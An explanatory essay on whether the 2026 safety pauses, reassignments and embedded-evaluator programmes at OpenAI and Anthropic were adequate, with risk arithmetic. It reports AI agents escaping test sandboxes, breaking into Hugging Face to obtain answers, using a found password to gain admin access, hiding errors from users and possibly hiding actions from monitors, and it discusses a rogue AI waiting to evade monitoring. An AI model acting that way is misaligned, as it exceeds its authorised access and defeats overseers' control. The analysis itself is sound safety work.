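# Judging Whether a Large AI Safety Effort Is Large Enough

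## What it means for a safety effort to be large enough

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through a fault in the system, malicious use or a loss of human control. The companies that build the most capable systems usually describe this work by how many people do it, how much money or computing power it takes, and how long it delayed a project. These figures measure the size of the work but don't show whether it is enough.

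On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial" in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) copied to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A day later, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, judged Amodei's whole essay a step in the right direction "but not far enough". Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary before the risk becomes very small.

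Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six-week delay. Amodei compared it with the gap between competing companies, while Lifland compared it with the time he thinks people need to learn to build such systems safely.

### Some terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its training starts with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. This is the stage that Anthropic put off. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model so that highly rated behaviour becomes more frequent. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described one common variety in 2023, in which the ratings come from a model of human preferences that developers build from hired workers'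 judgments. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that determine how the system operates. Companies count security as part of safety because anyone who steals the weights can run the model where its owner can't monitor it.

Vox defines alignment as getting a system to do what people ask of it. The Associated Press, in a story carried by WPXI, defines it more broadly as getting a system's conduct to match human values and intent. Safeguards against misuse address a different problem, in which a system obeys a person who wants to do harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives the examples of carrying out a cyberattack and building a biological weapon. He treats losing control of a model as a separate danger, which depends on how carefully developers train the model and how well they can look inside it.

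Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei describes it as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, which companies have had them do for years. At the other end, a model would build its own successor without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may soon.

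Using AI to speed up AI development can change how much safety work a company needs. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to the WPXI story, METR's researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. If a safety team needs a fixed number of months to check each step in capability, and the steps start to come twice as fast, the team has half as much time for each, even if its staff and budget stay the same.

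### Three baselines

People who call a safety effort large are comparing it with something, often without saying what. They may be comparing it with the company's past effort, with its rivals' efforts, or with the required level, which is the effort needed to reduce the risk to a stated acceptable level. An effort is adequate if the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place, is no higher than that acceptable level. So only a comparison with the required level can show that an effort is adequate, though the other comparisons can be useful for other questions.

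Comparing a company's effort with its own past shows whether it is doing more than before, but the result depends on which past episode is chosen. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, compares the six weeks with Anthropic's decision to hold back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result. Six weeks looks modest next to four months, but it is not obvious which delay was the larger sacrifice, because a company can use a finished model internally while its customers wait and cannot use a model it has not trained.

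Amodei's "very substantial" rests on a comparison with rivals. US frontier companies, he wrote, are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the Chinese lag at six to seven months, near the bottom of his range. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, and a little under a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one. These fractions measure how much of its lead Anthropic might lose by delaying. Accepting a large loss is some evidence that the company is serious, but weak evidence that the effort is large enough for safety.

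Comparing a company's safety effort with its rivals' is also an unreliable test, because the rivals' efforts change. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as apparently competing to look the most attuned to safety, while each tried not to slow down so much that customers would leave. To win that contest, a company only has to be ahead of the next one, whatever the next one's standard is. Amodei thinks the competition does real good and calls it a "Race to the Top". In his account, recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that this happens but still considers Anthropic's safety practice in general, as opposed to the six weeks, "woefully inadequate". Both could be right, since competition could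 raise every company's standard and still leave all of them below the required level.

A company still has a serious reason to consider its rivals. Roger Dearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, asked readers to suppose that fast development has about an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic does it and about 60% if anyone else does. He argued that, on those figures, stopping alone would be a bad bet for Anthropic, since the work would pass to people more likely to fail at it. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a company adds to what would exist anyway. It may well justify carrying on. But the residual risk in his example is still one in five, which very few people would call acceptable.

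The required level is harder to work with because it depends on an acceptable level of risk, of the kind that regulators in some other industries have written down, and on an estimate of how much each measure reduces the risk. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", but gives no number. He had come closer to stating a requirement in September 2026, in a passage that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wrote that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used the time for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Six weeks is about 12% of one year and 6% of two. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) measured Amodei's later proposals against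 this standard and concluded that the proposals would not provide the extra year or two. They left open whether a year or two would be enough.

Amodei and Lifland do disagree here. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States can probably make the risk very small. Lifland doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align an AI system far more capable than people. He concludes that the US lead over China is too short and that the two countries probably need an agreement. A reader who thinks the danger is slight would disagree with both and put the required level below six weeks, possibly at zero. All three could accept that six weeks is long by industry standards.

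In one respect, Anthropic's delay is designed to reach a required level of safety progress, because Amodei said the company would extend it if progress by January was not satisfactory. A delay that ends when the work meets a standard is better designed to ensure that enough work gets done than one that ends on a set date. The Tech Trenches post objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfactory.

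### Two invented examples

Both of the following cases are invented, and the numbers describe no real company.

In the first example, a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 50 work on safety. Some years later it has 4,000 employees, of whom 150 do. The absolute size of the safety effort, counted in people, has tripled. But the safety share, meaning safety effort as a fraction of the company's total effort of the same kind, has fallen from 5% to 3.75%. The company would need 200 safety staff to keep the old share.

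The company has tripled its safety staff, but safety has become a smaller part of what it does. Whether headcount or share is the better guide depends on the work. If safety staff mostly check what their colleagues build, the share matters more, because the amount to check grows with the number of colleagues. If they are looking for a method that would work for every model once found, headcount matters more, because the work depends less on the company's size. Neither figure shows how many people the job needs. It might need 60, in which case 150 is ample, or it might need 1,500.

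The second example concerns risk directly. Suppose that a company's activities carry a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster each year, that the acceptable level is 1 in 10,000, and that a new safety measure halves the risk. The residual risk is then 1 in 200 a year, which is 50 times too high:

(1/200) ÷ (1/10,000) = 50

If the company could find further measures that each halved the remaining risk, it would need seven halvings in all, including the one it has made. Six would bring the risk to 1 in 6,400, which is still too high, and seven would bring it to 1 in 12,800. The gap also widens over time. At 1 in 200 a year, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is about 4.9%, and at 1 in 10,000 a year it is about 0.1%.

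The measure was worth taking because it removed half a percentage point of yearly risk, slightly more than all the later halvings combined could remove. But even the most valuable safety effort a company ever makes can be inadequate.

The same measure would have been adequate if the initial risk had been 1 in 5,000, since halving that risk would have reached the acceptable level exactly. If the initial risk had been 1 in 20,000, the company would have needed no measure at all. Much of the argument over whether AI companies do enough is therefore about how dangerous AI is to begin with.

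### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

The invented examples also measure different things, people in one case and risk in the other. Evaluators of public programmes distinguish between inputs, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are what an organisation puts into the work, such as money, staff and time. Outputs are what the work directly produces, such as tests run or flaws fixed. The outcome is the change the work was meant to achieve, here a lower residual risk.

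Anthropic's November announcement described both inputs to its safety effort and outputs from it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others (an input), and that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (an output). Neither figure measures the chance that a thief could now copy the model weights. That chance depends on how many flaws remain and how serious they are, since a thief may need only one. It is also unclear whether 18,000 fixes are a good sign, because they could reflect unusual diligence or unusually poor security at the start. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI-driven searches for flaws were finding across the industry. If he is right, it reflects the new search tools more than anything specific to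 Anthropic.

A delay is also an input, and delaying training by six weeks may not delay dangerous capabilities by six weeks. Lifland points out that Anthropic put off pretraining while its other research continued. A LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs and would use the time for later stages of training on existing models. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that somebody inside would expose a sham after such a public statement. Outsiders have little to go on because, as the Tech Trenches post complains, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Its author still believes that something in the schedule moved. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. The filing is fairly good evidence that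 the delay was real, but it doesn't show whether dangerous capabilities will arrive any later.

Companies mostly announce inputs and outputs, such as how many people have changed jobs, because they can count them. Nobody can count the residual risk of a disaster that has not happened, and waiting does little to reveal it. In the second invented example, a company with a yearly risk of 1 in 200 has a 99.5% chance of getting through a given year without a disaster, compared with 99.99% at the acceptable level of 1 in 10,000, so one quiet year hardly distinguishes the two. To show from a clean record alone, with 95% confidence, that a constant yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 years without a disaster.

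Estimates of residual risk therefore have to come from indirect evidence, such as tests, near misses, and reasoning about how a failure could unfold. Specialists can reach very different figures from the same evidence. Lifland thinks contested judgment calls about blocking a model are more or less unavoidable, given the current state of risk assessment science. Companies also have a motive to keep their figures private. Readers could compare a published yearly risk of 1 in 200 with an acceptable level and object, but they can't make that comparison when a company reports only that 100 people have changed teams.

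Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. thezvi supports the requirement, and finds the risk reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google already publish enlightening and often embarrassing to the companies. But he does not know how a law could specify such a report in a way that would be hard for a determined company to game.

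## What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026, and both described their efforts mainly by inputs, such as weeks of delay and people reassigned. OpenAI stopped work after its systems broke into another company. Anthropic delayed training its next model and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

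In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skill of agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by using software tools. According to the company's account in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, the agents used a previously unknown bug to escape the test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models, to try to get the answers. METR, which investigated the break-in, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

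OpenAI's first response was to switch off its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that OpenAI restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the other work case by case. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication.

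By then OpenAI had another reason to slow down. On 7 August it had announced that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's internal safety rules call Critical. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns.

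Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. In September OpenAI wrote that the pause "did not halt all research", and its August post doesn't mention any pause in pretraining. OpenAI stopped one stage of training for one group of models, so the headline claim that it stopped training for two weeks is too broad.

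OpenAI announced the two-week pause after it had ended. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but the company kept holding back some smaller experimental runs. Neither post gives a start date for the pause or the hold, so outsiders can't work out exactly how long the large run was held. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September and limited the most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers.

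OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate leaves out the engineers' time and the value of the delayed research, which may well be larger.

Unlike a two-week pause, OpenAI's new monitoring will require computing power for as long as the company runs these models. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that the whole system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work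 it monitors. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI also published some evidence about outcomes. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added honeypots, which are tempting targets that test whether a model will attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. In tests where OpenAI told the models to develop exploits and switched off the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after the honeypots 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of forbidden hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol.

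These results come much closer to measuring risk than a count of weeks does. But they come from OpenAI's own tests, and models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them. UA.News reports that finding in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing earlier research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The results also describe only the model, while the July break-in depended partly on weaknesses in the test environment.

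### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. In August the company had begun installing network controls to keep research systems off the internet even if an attacker compromised one of them, but those controls did not prevent this. OpenAI contained the incident and again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, so the September pause evidently covered internal use as well as training.

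During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. The agents used these flaws and mistakes to escape their sandboxes (the sealed-off environments in which models run), move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and blocked internet access before it resumed training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

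The September findings are the best evidence available on whether OpenAI's earlier effort was large enough. OpenAI had spent weeks on security and called the cost great, but its own agents then found further ways out of the research environment within 11 days. The company deserves some credit for looking so hard and publishing the result. But the August work had fallen short of OpenAI's own aim for that environment, and finding several more holes in September gives little reason to believe that none remain.

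The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. On 23 October, OpenAI disclosed that it had restarted training 22 days earlier.

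Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for reliably staying within its scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

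Shelving a model after a poor test result is better evidence of a working standard than a two-week pause, because the result decided what happened to the product. But outsiders can't judge whether the pass mark is high enough without knowing what it is. The original Astra stayed on sale, and within weeks the blogger thezvi was looking ahead to version 6.2 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

OpenAI described some lasting changes in the same November post. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. The company has started writing safety cases, structured arguments with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also now considers it right to train frontier models without live internet access. It acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases.

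### Anthropic before November

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment from an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. It replaced this commitment with more flexible responses. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic did delay training later in the year, but not to fulfill the old commitment.

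Four of Anthropic's own models also reached real computer systems during safety tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026). An outside testing partner had left the internet connection on, although the instructions required it to be off. In one incident, an early version of a model working on an unsolvable task found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings there and opened an individual's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight or had coordinated with one another, and it notified everyone affected.

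Anthropic described its response in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability, paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers. Halting the tests is odd to count as safety work, because it removed the immediate danger of another break-in but also meant that Anthropic learned less about what its models could do while the halt lasted.

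The delay to pretraining, then put at "more than a month", first became public on 26 October in the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic described the decision as recent. The delay was meant to protect the model weights and other intellectual property from theft. Anthropic listed it among the risk factors, where a company tells investors what might go wrong, and warned that such delays could reduce its revenue and leave it behind competitors.

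According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, another risk factor Anthropic gave investors is that using AI to speed up its own research might make its models more capable faster than the company could develop and apply matching safety measures.

thezvi read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also pointed out that the business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. Five weeks later Amodei announced steps that went somewhat further than this reading suggested.

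### The measures of 30 November

Amodei wrote in his essay that the delay would last at least six weeks, with pretraining starting in January instead of November, as the company had planned. He added improving alignment to the reasons for the delay, and said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. According to the Associated Press story carried by WPXI, the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

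OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September don't use the phrases "out of an abundance of caution" or "as a precaution", which companies often use to explain costly steps. Neither phrase appears in the accounts of Amodei's essay by WPXI, Mathur, Scripps News or Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lotz uses the word "proactively" for the delay. Most of what OpenAI did was a response to an accident, so "precaution" would have been the wrong word for it. Its handling of Astra was closer to a precaution, because it tightened the controls on 7 August on preliminary evidence and only later, by 1 September, concluded that the model was at the Critical level.

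Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leads between rivals are short. But OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, also stopped some of its reinforcement learning between July and October, for two weeks and then for 11 days, or 25 days in all. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are different stages, so the 25 days can't simply be subtracted from the six weeks. Still, Anthropic probably lost less time relative to OpenAI over the half-year than six weeks suggests.

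Mathur gives the fullest account of how Anthropic is using the time. The dozens of technical employees it had already moved to safety projects came mainly from the teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning and running finished models. The further 100 or more include some senior technical leaders. thezvi takes a total headcount of about 5,300 from the prospectus, so each hundred people is a little under 2% of the company. Moving people from pretraining to safety strengthens safety work and also slows the work of making models more capable.

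Much of the work is meant to prevent theft. Besides fixing the 18,000 security issues, Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help. On alignment, it is improving its training data and reinforcement learning environments. Before using any significant algorithmic advance in training, it also now assesses how safe the advance is and how easily people can monitor the resulting model. Anthropic could continue these assessments after the delay ends and apply them to every later model.

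Anthropic also limited what it sells, though accounts differ on how far. Scripps News reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models until safety and security caught up, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Tech Trenches describes a narrower hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests. The narrower description fits the record better, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

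The remaining measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make later models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and said that Anthropic might lengthen it. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long.

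Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety work, and that Amodei names nobody who will check the 14 days. Even in good faith, it is hard to separate safety work from work that makes models more capable. For example, Anthropic lists better pretraining data as an alignment measure, but better data could easily make a model more capable too. Amodei's essay does acknowledge that an outside evaluator could judge such cases.

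The commercial cost of the November measures is hard to estimate. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence that investors expected no harm to the company. As Tech Trenches points out, an index provider was adding Anthropic to its indexes at that day's close, and index funds had to buy the shares whatever Amodei wrote. Amodei stressed the loss of ground to rivals, which will become visible only when the next models come out.

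### Whether outsiders can check the dates

Outsiders never saw Anthropic's original schedule and, as Tech Trenches points out, will not see when pretraining starts either. The prospectus partly answers this complaint by showing that Anthropic had decided on a delay by 26 October, before the planned November start, so Amodei did not invent it for his essay a month later. The prospectus and the essay also give the same purpose for the delay and roughly the same length.

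But the wording that Tech Trenches quotes doesn't mention a month, so it does not confirm that November was the original date. The prospectus also led to some confusion, with Hindustan Times reporting that Anthropic had paused training for more than a month. If the prospectus and the essay describe the same delay, as Tech Trenches believes, Anthropic delayed the start of a pretraining run and did not pause one already under way.

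OpenAI's dates are no easier to check. The company announced its two-week pause after the pause had ended, and announced the October restart three weeks after it happened. An outsider who could read the internal schedules and talk freely to staff could settle such questions at either company, and in September both companies promised to give outsiders this access.

### Embedded evaluators, promised and delivered

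An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist who works inside an AI company and judges its safety practices. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that day that OpenAI would do the same.

METR's researchers were already inside Anthropic when Amodei made the commitment. According to Tech Trenches, they stayed from 12 August to 29 October. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This result was uncomfortable for a company about to sell shares, and it became public two weeks before the listing. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR for much of the estimate. Amodei wrote in November that the company had since begun working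 with embedded evaluators.

OpenAI signed AI safety agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the announcement came in the same week that California sued the company, accusing it of putting growth ahead of safety. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US president and several AI companies. It said assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved partway through training. thezvi collected the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

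| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a further assessment, of monitoring, still awaits agreement on its scope |
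| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models; a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

These are serious investigations. Apollo's is the most directly relevant to residual risk because it will test whether training has rewarded models for undermining their safeguards and whether any model has tried to undermine them inside the company. One reason for concern, according to UA.News, is that OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that told its future versions to hide errors from users.

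Even so, the four organisations have much less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, which would probably discourage an employee worried about management from coming forward.

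Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. The published terms support the researchers' main point, and all three had worked closely with the kind of outside review in dispute, though they may be bitter about being fired.

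OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI said assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

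The reply makes a fair case for starting small, but it doesn't show that OpenAI kept Altman's promise. The rules on publication are better than the rules on access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers when its conclusions are weaker because of a redaction or because OpenAI refused to confirm something.

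thezvi was glad that the programme existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to set it up, and still concluded that it did not meet the September pledge. He also noticed that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR may find misbehaviour in the largest training run, but it has no brief to check when OpenAI paused a run, or whether the company met its own conditions before starting it again.

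## The argument that a large effort can be too small, and the replies

Many critics of OpenAI and Anthropic would object even if outsiders could confirm every date and headcount the companies gave in 2026. They mostly accept that the measures were real and costly, but think the remaining danger is far too great.

### The argument in four premises

1. Building frontier AI carries a risk of disaster of a certain size.
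2. Bringing that risk down to an acceptable level takes a certain amount of effort.
3. The companies' present effort is smaller than that.
4. The absolute size of the effort does nothing to close the gap, even if the effort is larger than any before it.

If all four are true, the effort is inadequate.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 4, which is close to arithmetic. The size of an effort can still be indirect evidence against premise 3, if the company first works out what the problem needs and then does that much. Anthropic's promise to extend its delay if progress is disappointing is weak evidence of this kind, because only Anthropic judges that progress.

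The main disputes are over the first two premises. People who think the danger is overstated reject the critics' view of premise 1. Amodei (2026) takes the danger seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the whole internet using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that investing in prevention was no longer enough and that companies also had to slow the improvement of their models.

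Amodei therefore came close to accepting premise 3 for the industry as it stood in September. He disagrees with the critics mainly over premise 2. That disagreement is hard to define precisely because he and Lifland both speak of making the risk "very small", which one reader may take to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million.

### What the critics want

thezvi, who is the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, directs his criticism at Anthropic's strategy. In his view the company is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so that it can also lead a race towards better safety practice, and its example draws rivals into both races. That would be a reasonable bargain if the best practice in the industry were good enough. Since he thinks Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate", he considers it a poor one. He grants that safeguards do solve most of the practical problems with today's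 systems, apart from their economic and social effects. So his complaint is mostly about systems that don't exist yet, and good results with present models do little to answer it.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose a more detailed alternative. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, they would go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. They don't expect much from the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research, which they call "nebulous".

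Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director and a former OpenAI researcher, goes further. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that he does not believe AI can be scaled safely. He wants the top companies to stop using their enormous computing power to improve their models.

The weak point of the AI Futures plan is that it needs China's cooperation to work well. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China was calling the American proposals for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic". That is a bad sign for negotiations, though Beijing might respond differently to a country that had already stopped. Lifland's plan does at least cover what to do if Beijing still won't cooperate.

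The researcher Katja Grace (2026) makes a more general argument in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She calls the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of underregulating it. Many people she meets worry about getting the rules exactly right, but she argues that a badly designed rule will usually just slow development more than intended, which she considers a small mistake.

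A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the word "minuscule". Let *L* be the loss from a disaster, *D* the cost of slowing down, and *r* the amount by which slowing down reduces the chance of the disaster. Slowing down is worthwhile, on average, if

*r* × *L* > *D*, or equivalently *r* > *D* ÷ *L*

If the disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay, slowing down only has to cut the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point to be worthwhile. If it would be 20 times as bad, the cut has to exceed five percentage points, and it is much harder to be confident of a cut that large.

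Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, *D* is larger than Grace suggests, because a needless delay of several years would lead to a great many deaths. Human extinction would still be a far greater loss, so Grace's conclusion still holds unless slowing down hardly reduces the risk.

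A permanent halt would be a more serious problem for her argument, because *D* would then include everything AI might ever have done for people. Grace thinks a permanent halt is unlikely. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She also admits she may be missing something. One commenter on her earlier post *AI pause: the case for ASAP* thought she was, and cited nuclear power as a case where something like an indefinite pause had already happened. The comparison deserves some weight, but a country has other ways to make electricity. If AI is as useful as Amodei expects, the pressure to restart would probably be much stronger.

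### How risk responds to a partial effort

An inadequate effort can still be worth making. How much it achieves depends on whether the danger comes from accidents or from a person or AI system looking for a way past the safeguards.

Take a system with ten independent sources of accident, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Removing nine of the sources leaves a 1% chance. Each removal lowers the chance by nearly one percentage point, so half the work gives roughly half the benefit.

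If a building has ten unlocked doors and a thief will try every one, locking nine of them changes the result very little, because the thief still finds the tenth.

| Removed or locked | Chance of at least one accident | Chance that the persistent thief gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 9.6% | 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 4.9% | 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.0% | 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 0% | 0% |

The thief's column is too pessimistic if somebody is watching the building. Suppose that the thief tries the doors in random order, that each locked door gives the guards a 20% chance of catching him, and that being caught ends the attempt. With nine doors locked, he gets in uncaught about 45% of the time:

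(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.45

So partial protection is worth much more when a company combines it with monitoring. But monitoring doesn't help against an AI that waits to act until it knows which gap in the protection it can use. Another commenter on Grace's post pointed out that a rogue AI smarter than people would have a strong incentive to wait until it was sure of success.

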